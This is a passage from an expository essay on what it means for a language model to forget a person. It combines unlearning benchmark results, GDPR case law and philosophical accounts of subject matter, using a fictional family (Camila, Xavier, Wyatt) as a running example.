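The comparison favours the complete list, because the algorithm trained on the same facts the researchers then tested. In a more informative follow-up, they kept the list at 20 pairs and replaced more and more of the gathered pairs with real ones. Forgetting improved steadily under most of the five algorithms. The main exception in the first comparison was an algorithm that teaches the model to answer "I don't know". It scored about 0.3 with the real list and 0.28 with the gathered one, but in both cases the correct answers kept a probability above a third. Ma and colleagues also found that facts added by fine-tuning, like those in TOFU, are more fragile than facts learned in the original training, so these figures may not carry over to real people.

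Li and colleagues tested four ways of building the list on eight real, famous people and measured how much of the correct answer still appeared in the model's replies. This score was 0.68 before unlearning. After NPO unlearning, it was 0.33 with MAGE's list, 0.37 with the Wikipedia list from Choi and colleagues, and still 0.68 with a list built by Ma and colleagues' method. Forgetting became weaker when Li and colleagues lowered the coverage required of MAGE's list. The advantage of MAGE's list was not universal, since on a smaller model one of the other unlearning algorithms lowered the score only from 0.70 to 0.67 with it.

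A fuller list of facts may also make removal more precise. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) compares an ordinary list with one built by asking about each type of relation, such as whom Harry Potter defeated. The second list covered nearly 90 per cent of the known facts. Unlearning with either list reduced the model's accuracy on the target to zero, but the fuller list preserved more of the model's other knowledge. Someone has to choose the types of relation beforehand, which may not be feasible for a real request.

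All of these figures measure coverage against a reference list, and these lists differ. Li and colleagues compared the 50 most frequent items in lists built by different methods for the same famous people and found little overlap. Some of this reflects chance and differences between the methods' prompts, but some comes from having no rule for where a person's facts end. Kim and colleagues record each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. They always make the target the subject, which resembles Perry's rule, but their follow-up questions also concern the objects, so the forget set can include the year a book by the person was published. By Perry's rule, the sentence "The book appeared in 1998" is about the book alone.

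### Names and the people who bear them

Ma and colleagues kept only questions that contain the person's name, but containing a name is different from being about the person. "The name 'Camila Flores' has twelve letters" contains her name but gives no information about her. If Camila is Wyatt's mother, "Wyatt's mother speaks Portuguese" is about her even though it does not name her.

If two women are called Camila Flores, a rule that matches names will delete facts about the wrong one. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) calls treating each string as one identity the extreme case of a simple solution, and notes that separating people or things that share a name is much harder. Some human names can also be mistaken for something other than a person, and *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) collects about 12,000 of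 them. Because names can be ambiguous, MAGE accepts a short description along with the name, but the description only helps if the model distinguishes between people with the same name.

Conversely, people can ask about someone without using the name. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) gives an example from TOFU about the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa. After four common unlearning methods, the model still gave her name when a reworded question described a leadership writer born in Taipei. That is a single example, but Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern on a larger scale in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*. They tested an 8-billion-parameter model on real people with a mix of probes, including aliases, descriptions, clues about relationships and questions in other languages. The probes recovered the target person 64 per cent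 of the time before unlearning, and between 54 and 75 per cent of the time after four existing methods.

After unlearning with ReGLU, one of those methods, the model named the targets in only 1.5 per cent of its responses to ordinary prompts, but the mixed probes still succeeded 72 per cent of the time. A test that only looked for names would have missed this. Mahmood and colleagues' own method looks for a pattern in the model's internal states that distinguishes the person from others, and trains the model to suppress it. This lowered recovery to 20 per cent. They caution that the other methods were not designed to withstand such probing, and they do not claim that their own permanently deletes the knowledge.

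Photographs and documents can also lead to facts about a person. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) invented 60 people, each with 24 images and a set of written facts, and trained models that handle both text and images. They then tried to make the models forget five of these people. With one method on a 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate on direct questions about the five people's attributes fell from 99 to 45 per cent. But the rate on questions that combined several clues to recover a relative or a relationship rose slightly, from 71 to 76 per cent. The original model, which had not been trained on the profiles, scored 24 per cent on these questions. The same method worked better on a model twice the size, where the two rates fell to 14 and 33 per cent, but that model also lost about a third of its ability to answer direct questions about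 the other people.

Perry's rule has trouble with descriptions too. On one standard reading of descriptions, different people could make the sentence "The leadership writer born in Taipei on 11 May 1991 won a prize" true in different situations. No particular woman is part of all those situations, so by Perry's rule the sentence isn't about Hsiao Yun-Hwa. A reader who knows her birthday would disagree. One could reply that the description stands for whoever actually fits it, as a name would, but then the engineer has to know who that is before deciding whether the sentence belongs in the forget set.

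Instructions in ordinary language leave the same decision to the model. For one of its comparisons, *Cortex* (2026) uses a prompt that tells a model to say it knows nothing about ten people, including Confucius, or about "anything directly related to them". It is unclear how much of Chinese philosophy that covers.

### Information "relating to" a person

For decades, European data protection law has had to define when information is about a person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. Someone can be identifiable without a name, for instance through a location or a combination of characteristics, so the law covers descriptions that Perry's rule may miss. Only living people have the right to erasure, so Camila can invoke it but her bank cannot.

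The Article 29 Working Party, then the advisory body of the EU's data protection regulators, explained "relating to" in its Opinion 4/2007. Information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its result, and any one of the three is enough. Content is the ordinary sense of "about", as when a medical report describes a patient. Purpose covers information that someone uses, or is likely to use, to evaluate or influence a person. The value of a house is primarily a fact about the house, but it relates to the owner when an official uses it to calculate the owner's tax. Result covers information whose use is likely to affect a person's rights or interests. A taxi company might track its cars only to send the nearest one to a customer, but the data can affect the drivers because it also shows how fast they drive.

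The Court of Justice of the EU adopted a very similar test in *Nowak* in 2017. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an examination and wanted access to his script. The Court held that his answers related to him because they showed what he knew and how he reasoned, were used to assess him, and could affect his career. It held that the examiner's comments related to both Nowak and the examiner. The same information can therefore be the personal data of two people who want different things done with it.

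In September 2025, in European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board, the Court ruled on comments that shareholders and creditors of a failed bank had submitted. It held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, so a regulator need not also examine the opinion's purpose or effect. Once codes have replaced the names, the comments' status as personal data depends on whether the organisation holding them can still identify the people who wrote them.

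The definition of personal data may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an attempt to cut the cost of compliance. In October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for replacing names with codes (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing definition remained in force.

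The legal test suits a database better than a language model. A tax office holds the value of a house for a known purpose, so a regulator can ask whom that purpose concerns. A language model that has learned the same value might use it in a homework exercise or in a report on the owner's finances. If every possible use counts, almost any fact could relate to almost anyone, much as Goodman's two principles made every sentence about everything. Counting only the content would bring the legal test close to Perry's. An engineer who has to fix the forget set in advance needs to choose a limited range of uses, and the Working Party's three criteria do not specify one.

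### False statements

False statements about a person count under Perry's rule, which depends only on what a situation would need to contain to make a sentence true. They also count in law. The Working Party wrote that information need not be true or proven to be personal data, and the GDPR's right to have inaccurate data corrected would make no sense otherwise. Under *Nowak*, however, a candidate cannot use that right to improve a wrong answer in an accountancy exam afterwards, because the script accurately records what he wrote.

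Including falsehoods makes the target much harder to list. A model holds a limited number of true facts about a person, but it could invent any number of false ones. The consistency check that Kim and colleagues use would catch a story like the one about the Norwegian man if ChatGPT told it every time, but would miss one that it made up once. Adding every conceivable accusation to the forget set would not solve this, because it would fill the set with things the model never learned.

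Li and colleagues found that the truth of the items in a forget set hardly affects the outcome. They had GPT-4 label the items in MAGE's lists as correct or incorrect and built mixtures ranging from entirely false to entirely true. Gradient ascent produced nearly the same results with all of them. They suggest that matching what the model has memorised matters more than being factually right. A simpler explanation is that the answer to every question in these lists is the target's name, so training against that answer makes the model less likely to produce the name, whether or not the person did what the question describes. If so, these experiments partly measure a drop in the model's tendency to name the target.

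Forgetting can also produce false statements. A model retrained without Hsiao Yun-Hwa's data gave another name, Chien-Ming Li, when asked about the writer from Taipei. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* treats the retrained model as the reference, and its proposed method gave a similar invented name. But if the description refers to Hsiao Yun-Hwa, that answer is a false statement about her. This hardly matters for an invented author, but a man whom a chatbot has called a murderer might prefer a model that retains a few true facts about him to one that retains none and guesses.

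### Sorting the three family facts

Perry's rule gives a clear subject matter for each of the three facts about the Flores and Ross family. Which of these facts Camila's request covers depends on whether it includes facts partly about her or only those entirely about her.

| Fact | Subject matter | Partly about Camila | Entirely about Camila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camila's child is Wyatt | {Camila, Wyatt} | yes | no |
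| Camila's husband is Xavier | {Camila, Xavier} | yes | no |
| Wyatt's father is Xavier | {Wyatt, Xavier} | no | no |

If the request covers only what is entirely about Camila, the model keeps all three facts, including the one she most wants it to forget. Almost any fact about a person's relationships would survive such a request. If the request covers anything partly about her, the model loses the first two facts and keeps the identity of Wyatt's father. Under either reading, unlike under the document view, the result is the same whether the facts came from one newsletter or from three separate pages.

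The AI has to forget the marriage because Camila is one of its subjects, regardless of its value as a clue to her child's name. European law might treat the third fact differently. Its content relates to Wyatt and Xavier, but it would also relate to Camila if someone used it to find out whether she had a child.

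## The target as a question the model should be unable to answer

Suppose Camila wants a model to forget only who her children are, and does not mind what it knows about her books or her husband. The target is then the question of who her children are, and the model has forgotten it when it has no idea of the answer. To apply this view, we need to know what a question is and what it means to have no idea of the answer.

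### Dividing up the possible worlds

In 1988, the philosopher David Lewis developed an influential account of subject matter using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. One of his examples in *Relevant implication* (1988, reprinted in 1997) is the 17th century. Two worlds are alike with respect to the 17th century if their 17th centuries are exact duplicates, or if neither world has one. They may differ in everything that happened afterwards. If we group together all the worlds that are alike in this respect, each world belongs to exactly one group. Lewis identifies the subject matter with this division, which is called a partition.

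Some subjects are not parts of the world. For the number of stars, another of Lewis's examples, possible worlds with no stars form one group, worlds with exactly one star form the next, and so on. Each group corresponds to a complete answer to "How many stars are there?", which is why Plebani and Spolaore (2020) say in *Subject Matter* that we can think of a subject matter as a question.

Suppose only three things can vary: whether Camila has a child, whether she is married and whether she is a dentist. There are then eight possible worlds.

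| World | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a child | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Is married | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Is a dentist | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The question whether she has a child divides the worlds into two groups. Asking about both the child and the marriage divides them into four:

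$$\text{child:}\quad 1\,2\,3\,4\;|\;5\,6\,7\,8$$

$$\text{child and marriage:}\quad 1\,2\;|\;3\,4\;|\;5\,6\;|\;7\,8$$

One subject includes another if it divides the other's groups of worlds into smaller ones, so the lower question includes the upper one. A statement is entirely about a subject if its truth never varies within any of that subject's groups. "Camila has no child" is false throughout worlds 1 to 4 and true throughout worlds 5 to 8, so it is entirely about whether she has a child. "Camila is a married mother" is true in worlds 1 and 2 but false in 3 and 4, so it is not entirely about the upper question, though it is entirely about the lower one. The finest subject separates any two worlds that differ in any way. Every statement is entirely about this subject, which Lewis calls "being" in *Things qua Truthmakers*.

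Unlike a set of objects, this account can distinguish "Jane is the mother of Beth" from "Beth is the mother of Jane", because the two sentences are true in different worlds. But forget sets usually consist of sentences, and one sentence can answer several questions. Plebani and Spolaore find five for "Al is married to Tom", depending on which words the speaker stresses: who is married to Tom, whom Al is married to, who is married to whom, how Al is related to Tom, and whether the two are married. "Camila's child is Wyatt" is just as ambiguous. Whether Wyatt is her child is a much smaller target than who her children are, which also covers how many she has. Linguists commonly assume that silent readers stress the second name by default, but that doesn't reliably indicate which question a requester wants the model to be unable to answer.

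### Having no idea of the answer

Lewis's theory suggests a standard for forgetting, though he was not writing about that subject. What the model retains should carry no information about which group the actual world is in.

On a loose reading, the retained knowledge only has to be compatible with every answer to the question. Plebani and Spolaore call two subjects orthogonal if every answer to one is compatible with every answer to the other, as with the number of dodos and the number of goats. On a strict reading, the retained knowledge must also leave every answer as probable as it would be for someone who knew nothing about this person in particular.

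The difference shows up in a simple case. A woman lives in one of four equally likely towns. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, using the formula

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where pᵢ is the probability of town i. Four equally likely towns give 2 bits, which matches the two yes-or-no questions it would take to find the right one. Now suppose the model has lost every sentence about where she lives but still knows that she works at a shipyard. Most shipyard workers live in the harbour town, so that town becomes 85 per cent likely and the other three 5 per cent each. The remaining uncertainty is

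$$H=-(0.85\log_2 0.85+3\times 0.05\log_2 0.05)\approx 0.20+0.65=0.85\text{ bits}$$

About 1.15 of the original 2 bits of information about her home remain, although no retained sentence mentions her home. All four towns are still possible, so the model meets the loose standard, but it fails the strict one.

Subtracting one uncertainty from the other works here because the towns started out equally likely. Suppose instead that 85 per cent of the region's people live in one town, and that the woman's employer makes all four equally likely. Uncertainty about her home would rise from 0.85 to 2 bits, but her employer would still be informative. A quantity called relative entropy handles both cases:

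$$D=\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here qᵢ is the baseline probability of town i, and pᵢ is its probability given what the model retains. D is about 1.15 bits in the first case and 1.30 in the second, and it is zero only when the retained knowledge leaves the baseline unchanged. Somebody has to choose that baseline. The population of each town gives a model some information about where anyone lives, and the model should not have to forget those populations to forget where one woman lives.

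### Forgetting a symbol in logic

Logicians have their own definition of forgetting, which is close to the loose standard. Fangzhen Lin and Ray Reiter introduced it to artificial intelligence in 1994, as a way for a program to forget a single fact, such as that John is a student, or the whole relation of being a student. The program's knowledge is a formula φ built from basic symbols, each of which is either true or false. To forget the symbol p, the program makes one copy of φ with "true" in place of p and another with "false" in its place, then joins the copies with "or":

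$$\text{forget}(\varphi,p)=\varphi[p/\text{true}]\;\lor\;\varphi[p/\text{false}]$$

George Boole had already described this operation in 1854. *Abductive forgetting* (2022) has a very simple example, in which forgetting B turns "A and B are true" into "A is true". The formula gives this result in two lines:

$$(A\land B)[B/\text{true}]=A,\qquad (A\land B)[B/\text{false}]=\text{false}$$

$$\text{forget}(A\land B,\,B)=A\lor\text{false}=A$$

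If the program knows only "A or B", forgetting B leaves it with nothing, because the first copy is true whatever A is.

*A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting* (Delgrande, 2017) extends the idea to any logic. The program keeps every consequence of its knowledge that can be stated without the forgotten symbols. Suppose it has two rules: if Camila works at the shipyard, she lives in the harbour town, and if she lives in the harbour town, she votes in the northern district. After forgetting the symbol for living in the harbour town, the program still has the rule that if she works at the shipyard, she votes in the northern district.

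Since the forgotten symbol no longer appears, the program's remaining knowledge is compatible both with her living in the harbour town and with her living elsewhere. But anyone with a map of the electoral districts could use the surviving rule to work out where she probably lives. The definition cannot account for this, because the map is not part of the program's knowledge and the logic cannot express "probably". It would also accept the shipyard example as forgetting, since every town remained possible. The result also depends on the choice of symbols. If the program had a second symbol for living near the harbour, forgetting the first would leave the second in place.

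### Erasing a concept from internal states

A neural network has no such symbols to replace. Researchers instead train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the answer from the network's internal states. If the probe succeeds, the states contain information about the answer, but if it fails, another probe might still succeed. LEACE, a method that Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, removes this doubt for linear probes, which multiply each number in a state by a weight and add up the results.

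Suppose that some texts describe people from a northern town and equally many describe people from a southern one, and that each internal state consists of just two numbers. The engineers label each text with its town, record the states and compute the average state for each label. If the average is (3, 1) for the north and (1, 1) for the south, a linear probe can use the first number to tell them apart. LEACE finds the smallest change to the states, measured by average squared distance, that makes the averages equal. Here it replaces the first number with the best linear prediction of it from the second. If the two numbers are uncorrelated, that prediction is always 2, the overall average. In general, with X for the state and Z for the answer, the method ensures that

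$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=z]=\mathbb{E}[X]\quad\text{for every answer }z$$

Belrose and colleagues proved that this condition holds exactly when no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess.

The strict standard requires the states to have the same full distribution for every answer, not only the same average. Suppose the state is a single number that is always 0 for the north and is −1 or 1, equally often, for the south. Both averages are 0, so LEACE would change nothing, but anyone who squared the number could tell the towns apart perfectly. LEACE also needs a fixed list of answers and many labelled texts, so it suits a general concept such as a word's part of speech, which Belrose and colleagues erased, better than the question of where one woman lives.

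### Information that survives unlearning

Methods that push a model away from the right outputs offer no comparable guarantee. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) examined classifiers after unlearning. Many leading methods appeared to succeed mainly because the last layer, which turns features from earlier layers into a label, no longer matched those features. The features still separated the forgotten material well, and a linear probe recovered nearly the original accuracy. They also showed that changing only the last layer can bring accuracy on the forgotten data close to zero while preserving it elsewhere, so testing the outputs can miss what the earlier layers retain.

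Probe accuracy can overstate how much a network has retained, because the probe itself learns from labelled examples and a network trained without cat images may still have general features that separate cats from dogs. The fairest comparison would be with the accuracy of a probe on a network retrained without the forgotten class.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by studying very small networks. Researchers can read what such a network has learned directly from its weights, the parameters that connect its units. The researchers trained two-layer networks to recognise whether an input satisfied at least one of several clauses. Each clause stood in for a concept, and a typical one required four particular parts of the input to be on. The researchers tuned three unlearning methods until a network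 never detected the target clause but still detected the others. They then trained it further on only the other clauses, and counted the target as recovered if its detection rate reached 80 per cent within 60 passes through the data.

| Method | Change in the weights that detect clauses | Networks that recovered the target | Median passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 46% | 37 |
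| Task vector | 0.004 | 83% | 14 |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0% | – |

The change in the weights is the distance between their old and new directions, where 0 means the direction is the same and 1 means the two are unrelated. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the target, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. Distillation trains a second network to imitate the first on data that leaves out the target.

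The further training included no examples of the target clause, so the networks that recovered it must have drawn on something left in their weights. For the first two methods, the weights moved back almost exactly along the line they had followed during unlearning, so random drift is an unlikely explanation. The distilled networks recovered the target only when the further training consisted of the target alone, and training on every clause was not enough. Language models are vastly larger, and Kodama and colleagues leave open whether the findings apply to them.

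### Every correlated fact counts

As the shipyard example suggests, the strict standard requires the model to forget more than the target itself. A woman's accent, the first digits of her phone number and her children's school are all evidence of where she lives. If the model may retain no information about her home, it must lose a large part of her biography, or else lose general knowledge such as where shipyard workers tend to live.

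Weak clues add up quickly, so it would not be enough to limit what each retained fact may reveal to, say, 0.1 bits. Suppose a clue is twice as likely to hold for someone from the harbour town as for someone from any of the other three. By itself, it raises the probability of the harbour town from 25 to 40 per cent and reveals about 0.08 bits. Five such clues, if independent within each town, raise the probability to 91 per cent and reveal about 1.44 bits, more than three times the sum of what they reveal separately. A limit would have to apply to everything the model retains, taken together, and it would not determine which clue to remove.

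Lewis's definition of "entirely about" is much narrower. The woman works at the shipyard in some of the worlds where she lives in the harbour town and not in others, so the sentence about her job is not entirely about her home. It is harder to say what a statement is partly about. Hawke objects that if a statement's subject is simply the division between the worlds where it is true and the worlds where it is false, a sentence of the form "A and B" need not be even partly about the subject of A.

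In the eight-world example, "Camila has a child and is a dentist" separates worlds 1 and 3 from the rest. The only subject this division shares with the question of whether she has a child is the trivial one, which puts all eight worlds in a single group. By the overlap test, the sentence is therefore not even partly about whether she has a child, although it says that she does. The information standard correctly counts the sentence as knowledge about whether she has a child, because a model that retains it can rule out worlds 5 to 8.

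Lewis was aware of the problem and tried several definitions of "partly about", but according to Hawke they all run into difficulties. Lewis's *Statements partly about observation* discusses an earlier attempt by A. J. Ayer, who counted a statement as factual if any observation would be relevant to whether it was true. Ayer was dissatisfied with this appeal to relevance and looked for something clearer. An engineer who relies on the information standard has the same problem, because almost anything can be slightly relevant to where a person lives.

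### Necessary truths

A necessary truth, such as 2 + 2 = 4, is true in every possible world. Its truth therefore never varies within a group under any partition, so by Lewis's definition it is entirely about every subject. Arithmetic would be entirely about Camila's children, so her request would cover all of it.

The information standard has the opposite defect. Suppose someone wants a model to forget whether 91 is a prime number. Since 91 = 7 × 13 in every possible world, the question has only one possible answer. The partition therefore has only one group, and there are 0 bits of uncertainty about which group the actual world is in. Because there is no information to have, a model that correctly answers "no" every time still passes the test for having forgotten.

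The philosophers do not discuss computer security, but the same reasoning seems to apply to much of it. Whether a given piece of code will overwrite its own memory on a certain input follows from the code and the rules of its programming language. Whether a cipher has a mathematical shortcut is also a matter of necessity. If so, Lewis's definition counts facts about such flaws as part of every request, while the information standard excludes them even from a request that names them. A partition can capture the question of which hospitals are exposed, because whether a particular hospital runs the faulty code is contingent, but it cannot capture the question of whether the attack works.

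Hawke reports that Lewis thought it a merely verbal question whether the single-group partition counts as a subject matter. Someone who doesn't count it can say that 2 + 2 = 4 has no proper subject, but this excludes arithmetic from every request, not only Camila's. In *Relevant implication*, Lewis also defended a related consequence, that a premise is relevant to any conclusion it implies. Since every premise implies every necessary truth, a remark about the weather is relevant to arithmetic in this sense.

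Lewis was nevertheless uneasy about necessary truths being about everything, and explored adding impossible worlds. If there is an impossible world in which 91 is prime, the question of whether 91 is prime divides the worlds into two groups, and a model can be ignorant of the answer. Lewis acknowledged that adding such worlds raises difficult issues. One that bears directly on forgetting is how much contradiction the worlds may contain. If some contain both "7 × 13 = 91" and "91 is prime", a model could retain the factorisation and still count as having forgotten that 91 is not prime. If all contradictions are ruled out, even those that only a long proof would reveal, impossible worlds cannot represent ignorance of mathematics.

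### How Camila is

One way to turn a request to forget everything about Camila into a question is to ask "How is Camila?", taken to cover every respect in which she could differ. Plebani and Spolaore follow Lewis in grouping possible worlds by a person's intrinsic properties, those that depend only on the person. Lewis's *Extrinsic Properties* gives shape and internal structure as examples, and contrasts them with being a brother, being in debt and being within three miles of Carfax, a crossroads in Oxford. Camila could have the same intrinsic properties in two worlds but be married in one and single in the other. Her marriage is therefore not entirely about her, and neither are her debts or her address, though people most often want to keep these kinds of fact private.

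Lewis accepted this result. He wrote that a statement that gives something an extrinsic property is not entirely about that thing, though it may be about a larger whole that contains it. The statement that Camila and Xavier are married might then be about the couple. But they could be just as they are and not be married, if the registrar had lacked the authority to marry them, so the whole that settles the question has to include the registrar and part of the legal system. A request that covered all of this would cover far more than Camila had in mind, including Xavier's diabetes, because his body is part of the whole.

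Under the information standard, the fact that Camila is married counts as knowledge about her after all. Her internal structure includes her brain, which presumably holds memories of the wedding, so that fact gives some information about those memories and therefore about how she is in herself. But by the same reasoning, almost everything that ever happened to her counts too.

A more practical remedy is to replace "How is Camila?" with direct questions about her relations, such as whom she is married to and where she lives. Combining these questions produces one finer partition that includes them all. But someone has to write the list, and the theory has no rule for deciding when the list covers everything about her.

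### What the family question removes

If the target is the question "Who are Camila's children?", the model must forget the sentence naming Wyatt because it answers the question. The other two facts are harder to classify because their effect depends on what else the model retains. "Wyatt's father is Xavier" reveals nothing about Camila's children unless the model retains something else that connects her with Xavier. The marriage alone reveals a little, for example that any child of hers may be called Ross. If the model retains both facts, Wyatt becomes the obvious answer, though not a certain one, because Xavier could have had him with someone else.

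The model can therefore keep only one of the two facts, and the question does not determine which. If it keeps the identity of Wyatt's father, it reveals less about Camila's children, but it must forget a marriage that she was content for it to retain.

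## The target as parts of what sentences say

On the fourth view, the target consists only of what sentences say. Camila's marriage is a clue to who her children are, but a sentence that reports the marriage says nothing about children. When one sentence says several things, the target can include some of them and leave out the rest. If a model knows that Camila has a child and is a dentist, and she wants it to forget that she has a child, it should still know that she is a dentist. To apply this view, we need an account of what counts as a part of what a sentence says.

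### Why sets of worlds are too coarse

Berto argues in *Hyperintensionality and Overfitting* that two sentences can be true in the same possible worlds and still say different things. "2 + 2 = 4" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" are both true in every world, but only the second is about triangles. Fermat's Last Theorem, that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, is also true in every world. If what a sentence says were the set of worlds in which it is true, anyone who knew that 2 + 2 = 4 would already have known the theorem, yet its proof runs to more than 130 pages.

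The same problem arises with ordinary sentences. Hawke adapts an example from Perry. "Jill tumbled down the hill" is true in the same worlds as "Jill tumbled down the hill and 2 + 2 = 4", but while Jack may have brought it about that Jill tumbled, he did not bring it about that 2 + 2 = 4.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks such examples are unreliable evidence. Berto reports his observation that people accept "Vera is a vixen because Vera is a female fox" but reject the reverse, although "vixen" and "female fox" are synonyms. If such judgements can mislead, a theory that adds distinctions to fit them all may be fitting errors. Berto replies that a theory can also be too simple for good data, and that our sense of when two sentences say the same thing is stable across many kinds of sentence. People who specify removal requests also have a practical reason to want finer distinctions,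 because sets of worlds cannot separate a flaw in a cipher from the rest of arithmetic.

### Truthmakers and falsemakers

Stephen Yablo proposed a finer account in his book *Aboutness* (2014). It relies on truthmakers, the specific ways a sentence can be true, and falsemakers, the specific ways it can be false. In Hawke's formal version, a truthmaker is a combination of simple facts that guarantees the sentence's truth and contains nothing unnecessary. Let p be "Camila has a child" and q be "Camila is a dentist".

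| Sentence | Truthmakers | Falsemakers |
|---|---|---|
| p | p | not p |
| p and q | p together with q | not p; not q |
| p or q | p; q | not p together with not q |

Both facts together make "p and q" true, and the absence of either makes it false. Either fact alone makes "p or q" true, and only the absence of both makes it false.

Yablo identifies the subject matter of a sentence with all its truthmakers and falsemakers. One subject matter includes another if every member of the second follows from some member of the first. The subject matter of p has two members, p and not p. The subject matter of "p and q" includes it, because p follows from the truthmaker "p together with q", and not p is itself a falsemaker of "p and q". "Camila has a child and is a dentist" is therefore partly about whether she has a child, a result that Lewis's theory could not produce.

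Kit Fine developed a rival account in papers from 2016 and 2017. His truthmakers are states, which are chunks of reality such as Camila's being a dentist, and two states can fuse into a larger one. Hawke, Hornischer and Berto (2024), in *Truth, Topicality, and Transparency*, explain that a state counts as an exact truthmaker only if all of it is relevant. If Plato and Socrates are both wearing red togas, that state guarantees that Plato is wearing one, but what Socrates is wearing is irrelevant. With ⊩ for "makes exactly true" and ⊔ for fusion, Fine's rules for "and" and "or" are

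$$s\Vdash p\land q\iff s=t\sqcup u \text{ for some } t\Vdash p \text{ and } u\Vdash q$$

$$s\Vdash p\lor q\iff s\Vdash p \;\text{ or }\; s\Vdash q$$

These rules give the same truthmakers as the table, but Fine fuses them into a single state, while Yablo keeps them as separate members of a set. The fusion is the same for "p and q" as for "p or q", because both sentences involve the state that makes p true and the state that makes q true. The two sentences therefore have the same subject matter on Fine's account but not on Yablo's.

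Fine also fuses in the falsemakers when he wants a sentence and its negation to share a subject matter. The result is often an impossible state, such as one in which Camila both is and is not a dentist. His theory allows such states because it treats states as basic entities. *Reply to Fine on Aboutness* (Yablo, 2018) contrasts this with treating them as sets of worlds. If truthmakers are sets of worlds, "91 = 7 × 13" and "2 + 2 = 4" have the same truthmaker, the set of all worlds, whereas Fine can assign them different states.

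### Parts and consequences

Yablo's test for content parts, which Hawke and colleagues quote, combines implication with subject matter. Writing S(A) for the subject matter of A, we can put it as

$$B\text{ is part of }A\iff A\text{ implies }B\;\text{ and }\;S(A)\text{ includes }S(B)$$

By this test, p is part of "p and q". p also implies "p or q", but "p or q" is not part of p, because one truthmaker of "p or q" is q, which follows neither from p nor from not p. Similarly, "Camila has a child" implies "Camila has a child or the Danube flows through Vienna", but the second sentence mentions a river that the first does not.

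The distinction between a fact's parts and its consequences matters for forgetting, because a model could lose every consequence of a fact only by forgetting everything it knows. Suppose Camila wants a model to forget that she has a child, along with everything that follows from it. One consequence is that Camila has a child or the Danube flows through Vienna. That sentence also follows from the fact that the Danube flows through Vienna, so the model would have to forget that fact too. The same argument applies to anything else the model knows. If the request covers only the target and its parts, the model can keep what it knows about the Danube.

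Yablo makes a related claim, which he calls immanent closure, that someone who knows something also knows its parts but need not know all its consequences. In an example from Hawke and colleagues, anyone who knows that Jane is an experienced fisherman and an actuary also knows that she is an experienced fisherman.

Consequences that are not parts are more doubtful. A neighbour who sees Camila's lights on may know that she is at home. It follows that she is not out while a burglar sits there with the lights on, but the neighbour has not ruled out that possibility. Yablo (2016), in *Open knowledge and changing the subject*, starts from standard theories, on which people know whatever they recognise as following from what they know. He asks whether defenders of those theories should still want to make sense of the apparent exceptions. Elgin (2021), in *Knowledge is closed under analytic content*,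 defends a principle close to Yablo's, on which knowing something requires knowing its analytic parts.

If immanent closure holds for a model, the model cannot forget a part while it still knows the whole. A model that knows Camila is a dentist with one child has not forgotten that she has a child, even if it answers "I don't know" when asked directly. A developer therefore has to find every sentence that contains the target as a part, which is a much smaller task than finding every sentence that is relevant to it. For example, "She works at the shipyard" makes it likely that a woman lives in the harbour town, but it does not contain "She lives in the harbour town" as a part.

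### Subtracting the target

After finding a sentence that contains the target, a developer must work out what should remain of the sentence once the target is removed. People do this kind of subtraction informally all the time. Morton (2014), reviewing *Aboutness*, gives the example of describing something as like a telegraph "but without the wires". Yablo (2012), in *Explanation, Extrapolation, and Existence*, tries to make the operation precise. He wants A − B, which is what remains of A after subtracting B, to yield A when combined with B but not to imply A by itself.

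He defines the remainder, A − B, one world at a time. Where B is true, A − B has the same truth value as A. Where B is false, A − B is true if some fact compatible with B guarantees that if B is true, so is A, and no such fact guarantees that if B is true, A is false. It is false in the reverse case. If there are no facts of either kind, or facts of both kinds, it has no truth value.

Subtracting "Snow is cold" from "Snow is cold and white" leaves a clean remainder, "Snow is white". Subtracting B, "Camila has a child", from A, "Camila has a child and is a dentist", works the same way. In a world where Camila is a childless dentist, her being a dentist is compatible with her having a child and guarantees that if she has one, A is true, so the remainder is true. In a world where she is neither a mother nor a dentist, her not being a dentist guarantees that if she has a child, A is false, so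 the remainder is false. A − B therefore has a truth value in every world and always agrees with "Camila is a dentist". An engineer can put "Camila has a child" in the forget set and "Camila is a dentist" in the retain set, and the content of the two instructions doesn't conflict.

Some subtractions leave nothing. Being red implies being coloured, but Schwarz observes in *Property Subtraction* that there seems to be no interesting further property we could add to being coloured to get being red. Yablo gives the example of subtracting "The tomato is red" from "The tomato is scarlet". It makes little sense to ask whether a green tomato fails to be scarlet only because it fails to be red. He also mentions subtracting "I swam" from "I swam three laps".

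"Camila has three children" minus "Camila has children" appears to be the same kind of case, because the "three" cannot be true of a woman who has no children. If Camila wants the model to forget that she has children, it must also forget how many. No better unlearning algorithm could avoid this, so a developer cannot coherently promise to keep the number. However, Schwarz warns against concluding too readily from examples like red that other properties cannot be split, so each case needs its own argument.

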